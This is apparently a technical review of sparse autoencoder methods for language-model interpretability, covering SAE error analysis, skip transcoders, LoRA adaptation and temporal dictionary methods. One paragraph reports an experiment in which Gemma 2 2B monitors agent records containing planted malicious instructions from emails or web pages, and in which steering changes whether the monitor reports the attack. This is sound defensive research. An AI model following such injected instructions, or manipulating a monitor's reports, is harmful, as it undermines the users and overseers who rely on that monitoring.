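To test whether the linear and nonlinear errors differ in content, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each. Both errors came from one SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. After about 100 million training tokens, the SAE trained on the linear error had an FVU of 0.54, and the one trained on the nonlinear error had an FVU of 0.59. Latents from the linear error also scored about five percentage points higher on automated interpretability, averaged over 1,000 latents from each SAE.

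These differences are modest, and the new SAE still reconstructed about 41% of the variance in the supposedly nonlinear part. The squared length of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict from the activation, which fits the idea that this error contains fewer missing features.

Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the SAE's error affect the model's predictions, so the nonlinear part isn't just noise. When the researchers added each part back to the SAE's reconstruction, the increase in loss from splicing it into the model shrank roughly in proportion to the part's size, with perhaps a slightly larger reduction than expected for the linear part.

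Larger SAEs also tend to have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicts a larger SAE's error well. On a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear error on each token stayed mostly the same.

### What "linearly predictable" means

A linear map can perfectly recover a sparse feature that the SAE lacks if the feature's direction is perpendicular to everything else. The same is true of a dense direction that the SAE ignores. So if a linear map predicts the SAE's error with a high $R^2$, we still can't tell whether a larger dictionary or a dense component would be the better remedy.

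Shrinkage, in which an SAE makes its reconstructions too short, would also produce linearly predictable error. For example, an SAE that always returned $0.9x$ would have the error $0.1x$. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% too short, but the predicted error has a cosine of only about 0.5 with the activation, so shrinkage can't fully explain why the error is linearly predictable.

The algebra of least squares shows a further limit. Let $Px$ be the best linear prediction of the SAE's output from the activation. An activation predicts itself perfectly, so the best linear prediction of $x - \mathrm{Sae}(x)$ is $x - Px$. Subtracting this from the error leaves

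$$e(x) - Bx = Px - \mathrm{Sae}(x)$$

The nonlinear error is thus the part of the SAE's output that isn't a linear function of the activation, with its sign reversed. A low nonlinear FVU therefore isn't evidence of a good dictionary, since an SAE that always returned the mean would have a nonlinear error of zero, and so would PCA. Freezing the dictionary prevents the linear map from taking over what the dictionary represents, but the map can still reproduce whatever the dictionary leaves out.

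Nonlinear error doesn't require nonlinear features in the language model either. Suppose one feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and the SAE has found its direction but ignores values below 1.5:

| Feature value | SAE output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

The error has zero correlation with the feature's value, so a linear map can't predict any of it. All of it counts as nonlinear, although the feature is a single direction and the SAE's dictionary contains that direction.

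Engels and colleagues offer a similar account. In their simulations with artificial activations, adding noise to the SAE's output mainly changed the estimated nonlinear error, with a correlation of 0.90. They infer that in real SAEs the nonlinear error consists mostly of mistakes in features the SAE has learned, while the linear error consists mostly of missing features and the dense term.

A poor encoder could cause such mistakes, so they replaced it with gradient pursuit, a slower method that searches for the best latents and values for each token. At the same L0, this reduced total FVU by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear FVU almost unchanged. This kind of better encoding doesn't solve the problem, though any method that picks about 60 latents from thousands will depend nonlinearly on the activation.

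The formula also complicates the test with new SAEs. The nonlinear error contains $-\mathrm{Sae}(x)$, a sum of the original dictionary's directions with their signs reversed. Some interpretable latents in an SAE trained on this error could therefore be original latents with reversed directions.

SAE outputs from the preceding residual stream and the attention and MLP sublayers predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error. These predictions could reduce the unexplained part of a circuit, but most of the error would remain.

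*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) later repeated the regressions at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained on medical text. These SAEs explained 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's. Their errors were less linearly predictable, but their nonlinear FVU was higher. The paper plausibly concludes that the specialised SAEs had captured more of the linear structure. The formula could explain the higher nonlinear FVU, since a dictionary that reconstructs more of the activation has more output that can be nonlinear. The experiment doesn't confirm that the nonlinear FVU stays constant at a fixed L0, because the target L0 rose with dictionary size, from 20 to about 650.

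### Skip transcoders

A transcoder avoids the copying problem because its target, an MLP sublayer's output $y$, differs from its input $x$. A skip transcoder adds an unrestricted linear path to the sparse dictionary:

$$\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} + W_{skip}\,x$$

Copying $x$ would usually approximate $y$ poorly. The linear path can still model any part of the MLP's behaviour that is close to linear, but the dictionary must model the rest.

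The linear path also removes a rank limit that ordinary transcoders have. Among tokens with the same 32 active latents, a TopK transcoder is a linear map of rank at most 32 plus a constant. An MLP with 768-dimensional activations can apply a map of much higher rank. $W_{skip}$ can have rank 768, so the latents no longer have to approximate a high-rank map a few directions at a time.

For a one-dimensional example, suppose an MLP computes

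$$y = 0.5\,x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$$

A ReLU transcoder without a linear path needs an antipodal pair of latents to represent $0.5\,x$, and one of the two is active on nearly every token. Adding the path removes the need for this pair, so the transcoder needs only the latent for $x$ above 2.

However, the linear path also makes the choice of latent ambiguous, because

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2) = (x-2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(2-x)$$

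The transcoder can replace a latent that is active when $x$ is above 2 with one that is active when $x$ is below 2, by adding $x-2$ through the linear path and the bias. If $x$ exceeds 2 on 10% of tokens, the first latent is active on 10% of tokens and the second on 90%, so a sparsity penalty favours the first. Adding the linear path can therefore turn a dense latent into a sparse one without changing the function the transcoder computes. If each latent were active on half the tokens, L0 would be the same for both.

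*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) used a skip transcoder for the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, with $k = 32$ and eight billion training tokens. $W_{dec}$ and $W_{skip}$ started at zero, and the bias started at the average MLP output. The linear path helped the transcoder imitate the MLP more closely without lowering interpretability scores. The paper also used an SAE on the residual stream, without a linear path, since such a path could have just copied the input.

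*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports the same benefit from earlier work on skip transcoders. In that work, transcoders had more interpretable latents on average than SAEs, with or without the linear path. Ordinary transcoders sometimes had higher reconstruction error than SAEs, and adding the linear path fixed this.

The interpretability scores cover only the latents, though. In Pythia-160M, $W_{skip}$ has $768^2 = 589{,}824$ entries per layer, none of which has to be labeled. If the linear path takes over structure that nobody can explain, the average score can stay the same or even improve. The results show that the linear path doesn't make the dictionary harder to interpret, but the whole replacement may not be easier to understand.

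### Tracing circuits through the linear path

Researchers often use transcoders to build attribution graphs, which trace how a model reaches its prediction on one prompt. The nodes are mainly active latents, input tokens and reconstruction errors, and the edges are linear effects between them. For example, a graph for Gemma 2 2B on the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" includes latents for Texas that lead to latents for saying "Austin".

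Linear paths can hide steps in such a graph. Suppose a latent adds the direction $d$ to the residual stream. If we hold normalisation fixed and ignore attention, then after two more layers with skip paths $W_1$ and $W_2$, the latent's direct contribution has become

$$(I+W_2)(I+W_1)\,d = d + W_1d + W_2d + W_2W_1d$$

These four terms are four routes through the model, and ten layers would give 1,024 routes. A graph can combine all of these routes into one edge between two latents. If the linear path of one MLP turned part of the Texas direction into the Austin direction, the graph would show the effect, but it would have no latent to label as the lookup of the capital.

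The same property may be an advantage. In a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues point out that the skip paths in skip transcoders, which they credit to Paulo and others, let a latent in one layer affect the outputs of many later MLPs. A latent in a cross-layer transcoder can do much the same, but that design has a separate decoder for each later layer and takes far more compute to train.

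They tested this with replacement scores, which measure how much of the influence in a graph comes from input tokens instead of error nodes. On GPT-2, skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error than ordinary ones at the same sparsity, but generally had worse replacement scores, except when very few latents were active. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip transcoders had a small net advantage, though cross-layer transcoders still did better.

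Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the linear path passes on errors from earlier layers. If its input combines contributions from latents with reconstruction error from those layers, $W_{skip}$ acts on both. Any part of the output can reduce the current layer's reconstruction error, but only the part that comes from latents counts toward the replacement score. The path can therefore help imitate the MLP while carrying earlier errors further through the model.

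They also fine-tuned the skip transcoders on GPT-2 so that a model built from them would match the original's predictions. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions, a measure of how much they differ, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. FVU barely changed, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705, so matching the original's predictions more closely didn't make the circuit easier to trace.

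Gemma Scope 2 includes transcoders with linear paths, but its SAEs have none. McDougall and colleagues trained each transcoder with and without a linear path, for every layer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They did the same for cross-layer transcoders on the two smallest models. In the cross-layer transcoders, each linear path connects only the input and output of the same MLP.

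The linear path was expected to handle simple changes such as rotations, leaving the dictionary to represent new or nonlinear structure. Adding the path lowered FVU at a given L0 for both kinds of transcoder. On one prompt for the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, graphs with linear paths also needed fewer latents to account for a given share of the circuit's influence.

This second result is weaker evidence of a simpler circuit. The count includes latents but not the linear maps, so moving part of the computation from a latent into $W_{skip}$ can lower the count without making the computation simpler. A fairer comparison would also measure how much of each edge passes through a linear path and check whether a researcher can explain what the path does there.

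### Adapting the model to the SAE

A low-rank term can also go into the language model's weights. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the SAE fixed and trained the model to work better with its reconstructions. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two narrow matrices to a frozen weight matrix $W_0$:

$$W_0\,x \;\rightarrow\; W_0\,x + A_1A_2\,x$$

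The rank of $A_1A_2$ was between 1 and 256. Training adjusted only these small matrices, so that the model's next-token probabilities with the SAE inserted came closer to those of the original model. For the JumpReLU SAEs of Gemma Scope, the researchers adapted only the layers after the SAE, because changing earlier layers would have changed how many latents were active.

After 15 million tokens of training, the adaptation had reduced the increase in loss from splicing in the SAE by 30% to 55%. The percentage reduction was largest for SAEs with low L0 and for larger models. On MMLU, Gemma 2 2B scored 49.3% without the SAE, 44.2% with it, and 45.8% with both the SAE and the adaptation, so the adaptation recovered about a third of the lost accuracy. However, it made the loss worse on 37% of tokens.

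The method helped more when several SAEs were inserted at once and their errors compounded. With seven SAEs in Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78. This could help with circuits that span many layers, although the researchers haven't yet shown that the resulting circuits are more faithful.

Adapting only the first layer after the SAE gave 88% of the reduction from adapting all later layers. That layer may be learning a fairly simple correction. If part of the SAE's error is predictable from its reconstruction, so that $x \approx \hat{x} + C\hat{x}$, then

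$$W_0\,x \approx (W_0 + W_0C)\,\hat{x}$$

A low-rank $C$ would then give the kind of change that LoRA can learn. But the later layers receive only $\hat{x}$, so they can learn to make better use of the information that remains but can't recover what the SAE has discarded from every token.

When only later layers change, the SAE gives the same latents and the same reconstruction error for every text as before. The drop in splice cost therefore means that the modified model depends less on what the dictionary leaves out, not that the dictionary explains the original activations any better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changing the model may be unacceptable for some purposes, but argue that inserting an SAE already changes the model's behaviour, and that LoRA brings it closer to the original. Activations in later layers also moved slightly closer to their original values, which is some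 evidence that the adapted model doesn't reach similar predictions in a very different way.

Their experiments with TopK SAEs also adapted the layers before the SAE. In Gemma 2 2B, single-latent probing accuracy rose from 0.732 to 0.760, while the automated interpretability score stayed at about 0.83. The dictionary was frozen, so the improvement in probing must come from changes in the activations it receives. This shows that concepts became easier to find in the adapted model, but it isn't evidence that the SAE became better at detecting them in the original Gemma.

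## Predicting the dense part from earlier tokens

*Priors in Time* introduces Temporal Feature Analysis, which treats the part of an activation that can be predicted from the activations at earlier tokens as the dense component, and gives a sparse code only to what the current token adds. PC1 bypass and the low-rank branch instead identify dense directions mainly by how much variance they explain.

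### How activations change along a text

The researchers began with two measurements on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. To estimate how many dimensions the activations use at position $t$, they collected activations at that position from many texts, scaled them to length one, and compared pairs from different texts:

$$d(t) = \frac{1}{E\left[(x_t^{T}x_t')^2\right]}$$

If the activations spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions, $d(t)$ equals $k$. The estimate rose steadily along the text but stayed nearly constant when the researchers shuffled the positions within each text.

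The estimate doesn't show their conclusion that later activations contain more concepts and need more latents, because it pools many texts. Suppose every activation contains exactly one of 100 equally common concepts with perpendicular directions. Then $d(t)$ is 100, although one latent is enough for any single activation. $d(t)$ could rise simply because texts have less in common the longer they run.

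For the second measurement, the researchers projected each activation onto the span of the activations before it. With 500 earlier tokens, the projection accounted for up to 80% of the variance. A random 500-dimensional subspace of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would capture only about 22%, so activations do resemble their context. But the projection's coefficients are fitted to the current activation, so the 80% measures how well earlier activations can reconstruct it, rather than how well they could predict it. The researchers used random directions and the first token as baselines. Activations from 500 tokens of an unrelated text would be a stricter baseline, because all activations at one layer share some high-variance directions.

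### The independence argument

An SAE's loss adds up one error and one sparsity penalty per token. In Bayesian terms, the squared error is a negative log-likelihood and the penalty is a negative log-prior, so adding penalties amounts to multiplying probabilities:

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda S(z_t)}$$

Under this prior, the codes at different tokens are independent and follow the same distribution, so the number of active latents should on average be the same at token 5 as at token 500. With JumpReLU, a cooking latent that stays active through a 200-token recipe adds $200\lambda$ to the loss, even though its activity is predictable after the first few tokens.

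However, a prior is only a preference, so this argument shows that the loss doesn't favour codes that are consistent over time, but it doesn't show that SAEs can't learn them. The encoder reads an activation that already contains context, so a latent can stay active for as long as its concept stays relevant. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs can also use more latents late in a text, while TopK SAEs use a fixed number per token.

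*Priors in Time* also proves that if activations near some point vary in $m$ independent directions, but the SAE can use only $K < m$ latents at once, an accurate SAE has to switch between sets of latents as the activation moves. This is because any fixed set of $K$ latents covers at most $K$ dimensions. With this switching, a gradual change in meaning would look like unrelated latents turning on and off. Whether this happens in practice depends on how many directions activations vary in locally, which $d(t)$ doesn't measure.

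### The algorithm

The method describes each activation with two codes that share one dictionary:

$$x_t \approx D\,(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t})$$

This is the sparse-plus-dense equation with a dense part that changes from token to token. The predictive code $z_{p,t}$ has no sparsity constraint, while the novel code $z_{n,t}$ is sparse.

To compute the predictive code, the method first turns every activation into a vector $u_s = \mathrm{ReLU}(D^{T}x_s)$. An attention module compares $u_t$ with the vectors at earlier tokens and gives each earlier token a weight $w_{ts}$. In simplified form, with a learned matrix $V$, it then averages:

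$$q_t = \sum_{s<t} w_{ts}\,V u_s$$

The vector $Dq_t$ gives a direction in activation space. Projecting the activation onto it sets the scale:

$$z_{p,t} = \alpha_t\,q_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{(Dq_t)^{T}x_t}{\|Dq_t\|^2}$$

This makes the remainder perpendicular to the prediction. A TopK or BatchTopK rule $\sigma$ then encodes the remainder:

$$z_{n,t} = \sigma\left(D^{T}(x_t - Dz_{p,t})\right)$$

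The loss penalises only the novel code:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\|x_t - D(z_{p,t}+z_{n,t})\|^2 + \lambda\,S(z_{n,t})\right]$$

A three-dimensional example uses the sentence "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. At "boat", the module gives weights of 0.4 to "old", 0.4 to "man" and 0.1 to each "the". The vectors it retrieves correspond to (2.5, 0, 0) for "old", (0, 2.5, 0) for "man" and zero for both articles, so their weighted average is (1, 1, 0). If the activation at "boat" is (5, 3, 2), the scale is $8/2 = 4$ and the predictable part is (4, 4, 0). The novel code has to represent the remainder, (1, −1, 2). One latent along the third axis, perhaps for boats, could reproduce (0, 0, 2) and leave an error of (1, −1, 0). The first "The" has no earlier tokens, so its whole activation goes to the novel code.

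The module uses the current activation to determine which tokens to attend to and to set the scale of the prediction, so the prediction doesn't depend on earlier tokens alone. If "boat" appeared a second time, the module could retrieve information from the first occurrence and count much of the word's own meaning as predictable.

Training doesn't always produce the same split. The novel code dominates at first because reconstructing an activation is easier than predicting it. The predictive code normally takes over later, but on Llama with TopK, the novel code often took over again and left the prediction useless. Switching to BatchTopK fixed this. At layer 26 of Llama's 32 layers, the predictive code never dominated. The researchers suggest this is because late layers discard context they no longer need, but the unstable runs show that the outcome also depends on the optimiser and the sparsity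 rule.

### What the two parts reconstruct

The researchers trained the method and several SAEs on a billion activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. The table gives their results on web text. Normalised error appears to be squared error divided by the activations' squared length. Unlike variance explained, this gives credit for reproducing the mean.

| Reconstruction | Normalised error | Variance explained |
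|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.19 | 69% |
| TopK SAE | 0.144 | 78% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.139 | 79% |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 0.139 | 79% |
| Its predictive part alone | 0.49 | 17% |
| Its novel part alone | 4.28 | 66% |
| Attention module trained without a novel code | 0.36 | 40% |

Overall, the method only matches a BatchTopK SAE, despite the added attention module. The predictive part makes up about 80% of the reconstruction's length but explains only 17% of the variance. The researchers describe the length figure as in line with the 80% from their projection test, although that test measured variance.

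Much of the predictive part's length must therefore come from something nearly constant. The novel part's scores suggest the same. It explains 66% of the variance, yet its squared error is four times the activations' squared length, which is possible only if most of that error is a constant offset. Much of the predictive part's output seems to be the mean activation, which an ordinary bias could supply without attention.

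Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, trained their own version on half as many tokens, with 20 active latents in the novel code. On Gemma 2 2B it explained 62% of the variance, compared with 73% for a BatchTopK SAE. Its attention module alone had about 1.07 billion parameters, while the whole BatchTopK SAE had 75.5 million.

### Stories, sentences, grids and conversations

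The strongest results come from 50 short stories with abrupt changes of event, which the researchers had GPT-5 write and label by event. In one, two girls look at the stars until one of them opens a laptop and types Python code. Predictive codes were much more similar for tokens in the same event than for tokens in different events, while SAE codes and novel codes showed little similarity between tokens in either case. The researchers subtracted the mean code before comparing, so a constant component can't explain this result.

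They also used a Fourier transform to split activations into slowly and quickly changing parts. They then measured how closely the pattern of similarities between tokens in each code matched the pattern in each part, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Code | Match with slow part | Match with fast part |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Predictive | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The separation is clear, but any average over earlier tokens changes slowly. A moving average of the raw activations might match the slow part just as well and also form blocks around events. Without that baseline, it's hard to tell how much the trained attention contributes.

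"The old man the boat" is a garden-path sentence, which leads readers to a wrong first interpretation. In such sentences, clusters of predictive codes matched the correct parse, while clusters of SAE codes matched the misleading one. The researchers then compared 50 garden-path sentences with unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat", by measuring the similarity between the average codes of the subject, verb and object phrases. These similarities barely differed between the two versions for predictive codes, but differed a lot for the other codes. The researchers take this stability as a sign that the predictive code tracks the grammar. A code that contained no grammatical information would be equally stable, so the clusters are better evidence.

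In the grid experiment, which also included an intervention, the researchers assigned ordinary words to the nodes of a 3 × 3 grid and gave the model a random walk of 500 words, in which each word is a neighbour of the one before. With enough context, language models start to predict valid neighbours, and their activations take on the shape of the grid. A two-dimensional PCA plot of the predictive codes showed the grid clearly, while the other codes showed it only in part. Averaging alone could again produce this result, because neighbouring words keep appearing close together in the walk.

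When the researchers replaced the last token's representation with that of another node, the model's predictions moved to the new node's neighbours for four of the nine nodes. SAE codes had essentially no such effect, but two of the four nodes also responded to edits of the novel code. This is the best evidence that the predictive code contains something the model uses, though it comes from one artificial task and the replacement failed for most nodes.

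The dialogue experiment ran the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on the first 350 tokens of each of 1,000 UltraChat conversations, although every method had been trained on activations from the base version. In two-dimensional maps, only the predictive codes cleanly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's, with a smooth progression from early to late positions. The predictive codes also followed much straighter paths, with a winding score of about 2 compared with 25 to 30 for the other codes. It makes sense for a dense component to carry speaker and position, and ordinary SAEs already have latents that track position.

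### Source, geometry and meaning

The attention weights show which earlier tokens the method used to rebuild part of an activation, but not whether the language model got the information from those tokens. Gemma has its own attention heads, and the added module is trained only to reduce reconstruction error. The module might recover a topic from the previous sentence even if Gemma got it from the title.

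On sequences of stories, web text and code, the predictive code used about 2,000 dictionary elements but had an effective rank of 20 to 30, compared with about 400 for the novel code. The dense part is therefore closer to a signal in a few dimensions than to one spread over hundreds. Within a text, it changes smoothly and tracks events and speakers.

The meaning of the predictive code remains mostly unexplained. The researchers didn't label its elements or show what any single one contributes, and with 2,000 in use, labels would be hard to apply to one token. They did inspect the novel code with the usual tools, and gave selected examples of readable latents for optimism, manipulation, universities and slang. In Luo and colleagues' version, moving context into a dense part made the sparse part harder to explain. Their automatic scores for explanations of novel latents averaged 0.78 on Gemma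 2 2B and 0.74 on Pythia-160M, compared with 0.87 and 0.91 for BatchTopK SAEs.

One way to interpret the slow part is to train a separate dictionary on it. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) averaged the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct over each turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. In one hand-picked example, a reply wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9. The turn-averaged SAE's active latents included one for wrong answers to this kind of puzzle, while an ordinary SAE's top latents concerned digits and number systems but not the mistake.

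Der and colleagues also tried a full split, with one SAE for the turn's average and another for each token's difference from it. With the same total of 128 active latents, the split had a normalised error of 0.212, compared with 0.162 for an ordinary SAE. Removing a turn-level latent also no longer affected the token-level latents, because it shifts every token and the average by the same amount and so leaves the differences unchanged.

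### Persistence in individual latents

Luo and colleagues keep context inside the sparse dictionary. They first found that later activations stay aligned with an ordinary latent's direction after it switches off, and that this alignment fades more slowly in real documents than in text stitched together from unrelated sentences. But adding each latent's previous value to an SAE's reconstruction, with a fitted weight per latent, removed only 0.4% of the error on Gemma 2 2B and at most 0.9% on Pythia-160M. An SAE that encodes only the current activation already captures most of the context useful for reconstructing it.

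A Persistent SAE computes a sparse activation $a_j^{(t)}$ for latent $j$ at each token and blends it into a running state:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j\,h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)}$$

The decoder reconstructs the language model's activation from $h$ instead of $a$. Each latent learns its own coefficient $\lambda_j$, between 0 and 0.999. If a latent with $\lambda_j = 0.9$ is active on only one token, with a value of 10, its state is 1.0 at that token, then 0.9 and 0.81 at the next two. With $\lambda_j = 0.13$, close to the median in Pythia-160M, the state is 8.7, then 1.1 and 0.15.

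On Gemma 2 2B, the Persistent SAE explained 73% of the variance, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, an earlier method, explained 70% (*Priors in Time* later adopted a similar name). *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* distinguishes high-level information, such as meaning and intent, from local information about the token, and its training encourages a preset group of latents to stay similar on neighbouring tokens. A Persistent SAE instead learns how long each latent should last.

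The slowest 1% of latents in the Persistent SAE tended to respond to broad subjects such as cosmology or ethnic conflict. A linear probe on their states alone identified the subject of exam questions with an AUC of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. Using all latents gave 0.83, and a random 1% of BatchTopK latents gave 0.52. So one can use the learned coefficients, without any labels, to find latents that track the subject.

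Averaging also explains part of this. When Luo and colleagues applied a fixed $\lambda = 0.9$ to all the latents of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, the AUC with the full dictionary rose from 0.79 to 0.91, higher than for the Persistent SAE. But the reconstruction then explained only 25% of the variance, or 33% with a refitted decoder. Smoothing can thus make a topic easier to read while discarding most of the activation. This is a reason to be cautious about the smooth predictive codes as well.

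A second test used records of AI agents that encountered malicious instructions in emails or web pages but didn't follow them. Gemma 2 2B read the records as an outside monitor. Up to 350 tokens after the suspicious text, slow latents gave a clearer signal of the attack than the other codes. Pushing Gemma's activation along the slow latents' directions also had the largest effect on whether it reported an attack. This effect was on the monitor, not on the agent that encountered the instructions.

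### What each method can represent

| On Gemma 2 2B, as trained by Luo and colleagues | Temporal Feature Analysis | Persistent SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 62% | 73% |
| Parameters added for context | about 1.07 billion | 16,384 |
| Nonzero entries the decoder reads per token | 3,678 | 560 |
| Average explanation score | 0.78 (novel code only) | 0.85 (whole dictionary) |

Attention can retrieve information from any earlier token at full strength and combine several tokens into a new direction. It can therefore represent structure found in only one text, such as the word grid, or a topic that returns after a long digression. This flexibility would also suit context-binding latents, whose content seems to change between documents. The drawback is that the dense code has thousands of unlabelled entries.

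A Persistent SAE can carry forward only what a latent has already detected, along that latent's own direction. Blending past values can't change a representation of "old" as an adjective into one of "old" as the subject of a sentence. It also can't keep a single event at full strength, because the later values of the state add up to at most the original activation, however large $\lambda_j$ is. The longer the state lasts, the weaker it must be. A slow latent stays strong only if the encoder keeps reactivating it, and its state lingers after the topic changes.

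In return, researchers can inspect a latent for every part of the context. Explanations of slow latents score lower on average than explanations of fast ones (0.79 versus 0.89), but the score tests whether an explanation predicts activity at particular tokens, which suits latents for single words better than latents for whole passages. The decoder's 560 entries also far outnumber the 20 or so latents active at each token. Most are small values left over from earlier activity, and the 40 largest alone explain 72% of the variance. On this evidence, an SAE can represent persistent information without a separate dense component, at least when that information stays along fixed directions.

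## Testing whether the split explains or only relabels

Adding a separate dense component usually makes the dictionary cleaner. The sparse latents may now represent only what they represent well, and the dense component may be a well-defined object that researchers can study by itself. Alternatively, the dictionary may only look cleaner because the score no longer penalizes it for the hardest part of the activation.

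The case for splitting starts with the fact that people read a dictionary one latent at a time, which works when a latent is active on a few passages with something in common. It doesn't work well for a signal that is present on every token. The SAE has to represent that signal with antipodal pairs of latents, or with tiles whose other parts cancel, and ablating one of those latents mostly measures the effect of breaking the cancellation. A separate coefficient avoids this and gives researchers a single quantity to experiment on. Delisle and Tan, for example, replaced the PC1 coefficient with its average at each position, which would have been awkward with the 62 tiles that share PC1 in an ordinary SAE for Llama-3.1-8B.

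The objection to the split is that it changes what has to be explained. Interpretability scores are usually averages over latents, so removing the lowest-scoring latents raises the average even if nobody has learned anything. Suppose 100 latents are active on a token, 90 with a score of 0.85 and ten dense ones with a score of 0.55, for an average of 0.82. Replacing the dense latents with ten dense coefficients raises the average to 0.85, although the other 90 latents are unchanged. Developers don't usually score the dense coefficients, so they can keep raising the average by enlarging the dense component. The unscored component may also matter most for the model's predictions, judging by how badly Gemma 2 2B predicted text without the 24-dimensional branch.

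The ten dense latents had poor explanations even before the split, so the old average didn't reflect any understanding of them, but their low scores did lower it. A simple remedy is to keep the ten dense coefficients in the average and score each at 0.5, the chance level, until someone explains it. The average is then 0.815, with no gain from leaving the coefficients unscored. Most dense coefficients would probably stay at chance for now, since Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found.

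### Counting bits

Compression offers a way to compare the two descriptions without relying on anyone's labels. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to another person, and prefer the SAE that needs the fewest bits for a given error. If $L_0$ latents are active out of $M$ and each value takes $B$ bits, the cost per token is at most about

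$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 M)$$

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify an active latent. The receiver also needs the decoder, but it is sent only once, so it adds little per token over many tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues set $B$ to 7, which is an 8-bit number without its sign bit, because latents can't be negative. For a GPT-2 SAE with 65 active latents out of 25,000, this gives 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the 768 entries of the activation at 7 bits each. The comparison somewhat favors the SAE, because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance.

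Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents, and 24 antipodal pairs of them represent its dense subspace, with exactly one latent of each pair active on every token. A dense component could replace the pairs with 24 signed coefficients.

| How to send the 24 values | Bits for each value | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| Name each active latent by its index | 14 for the index, 7 for the size | 504 |
| Send 24 dense coefficients in a fixed order | 1 for the sign, 7 for the size | 192 |
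| Keep the pairs of latents, but send them in a fixed order | 1 for which latent is active, 7 for the size | 192 |

The dense component saves 312 bits compared with naming every latent. The original SAE gives the same saving once the sender and receiver agree that one latent of each pair is always active, because they then need only one bit per pair to identify the active latent. That bit carries the same information as a sign, and the directions and reconstruction are unchanged. The saving therefore isn't strong support for the dense component, since it comes from the coding rule, which can be used without knowing what any of the 24 values means.

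The 504-bit figure is also higher than the method requires. Ayonrinde and colleagues use the formula above as an upper bound, and the exact number of bits is the entropy of each latent's values. Under that measure, a latent that is active on every token needs no bits to identify it. If each latent in a pair is active on half of all tokens, coding the two separately takes one bit each to indicate whether they are active, plus 7 for the active one's size, which makes 9 bits per pair and 216 in total. An ordinary entropy code therefore achieves most of the reduction without using the fact that the latents form pairs.

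In addition to a short code, Ayonrinde and colleagues require "independent additivity", which means that one can understand each feature separately and add up the explanations. The coefficients of a dense subspace with arbitrary axes fail this requirement, because rotating the axes changes all of them without changing the activation. But several coefficients can count as one multi-dimensional feature, so a dense component could meet the requirement if someone could explain it as a whole. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat codes as explanations for convenience, and acknowledge that someone would still have to interpret them.

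Description length is a better test of understanding if an explanation has to save bits by predicting well. Suppose a researcher claims that a dense coefficient tracks position in the text. The receiver knows each token's position, so if the claim is right, the receiver can partly predict the coefficient, and sending it takes fewer bits. The label "PCA latent" would save no bits, because it doesn't help predict the coefficient. For a roughly Gaussian coefficient, predicting 90% of the variance saves $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 10 \approx 1.7$ bits out of 8, and predicting 99% saves 3.3. In Llama-3.1-8B, position would account for nearly everything about PC1 that matters to the model's predictions.

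### What a split should have to show

Each of these tests rules out a cheaper explanation for the improvement that a split brings.

| Test | What else could explain the improvement |
|---|---|
| Compare with an ordinary SAE that uses the same total number of coefficients | The dense component adds coefficients that L0 doesn't count |
| Use random directions, and then the top principal components, as the dense component | Any extra directions would help, or PCA would do as well as training |
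| Retrain with other seeds and other data | The result depends on the initialisation or the sample of text |
| Predict the dense coefficients, or their effects, from a stated explanation | The component has a name but no explanation |
| Replace the dense part with values from similar tokens | Removing it creates activations that the model never normally has |
| Search the dense part for concepts that should be sparse | The dictionary is cleaner because some concepts have left it |

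Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing SAEs at several levels of sparsity, because many scores depend strongly on L0. For a split, L0 should include the dense coefficients.

Random directions are a weak control on their own. Beating them shows that the choice of direction matters, but they usually capture far less variance than the first principal component, so the comparison doesn't separate a direction's meaning from its variance. Principal components are a harder comparison for a trained branch because they capture as much variance as any fixed directions can.

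Replacement values should come from tokens at the same position in similar texts to avoid the unusual activations that complicate the main ablation result for the low-rank branch.

### Stable subspaces and hidden features

Retraining reveals little about a component taken directly from PCA, because PCA has no random initialisation and gives the same PC1 every time on the same data. Comparing seeds is more informative for trained branches and for the dictionary beside the dense component, but even a more stable dictionary can be misleading.

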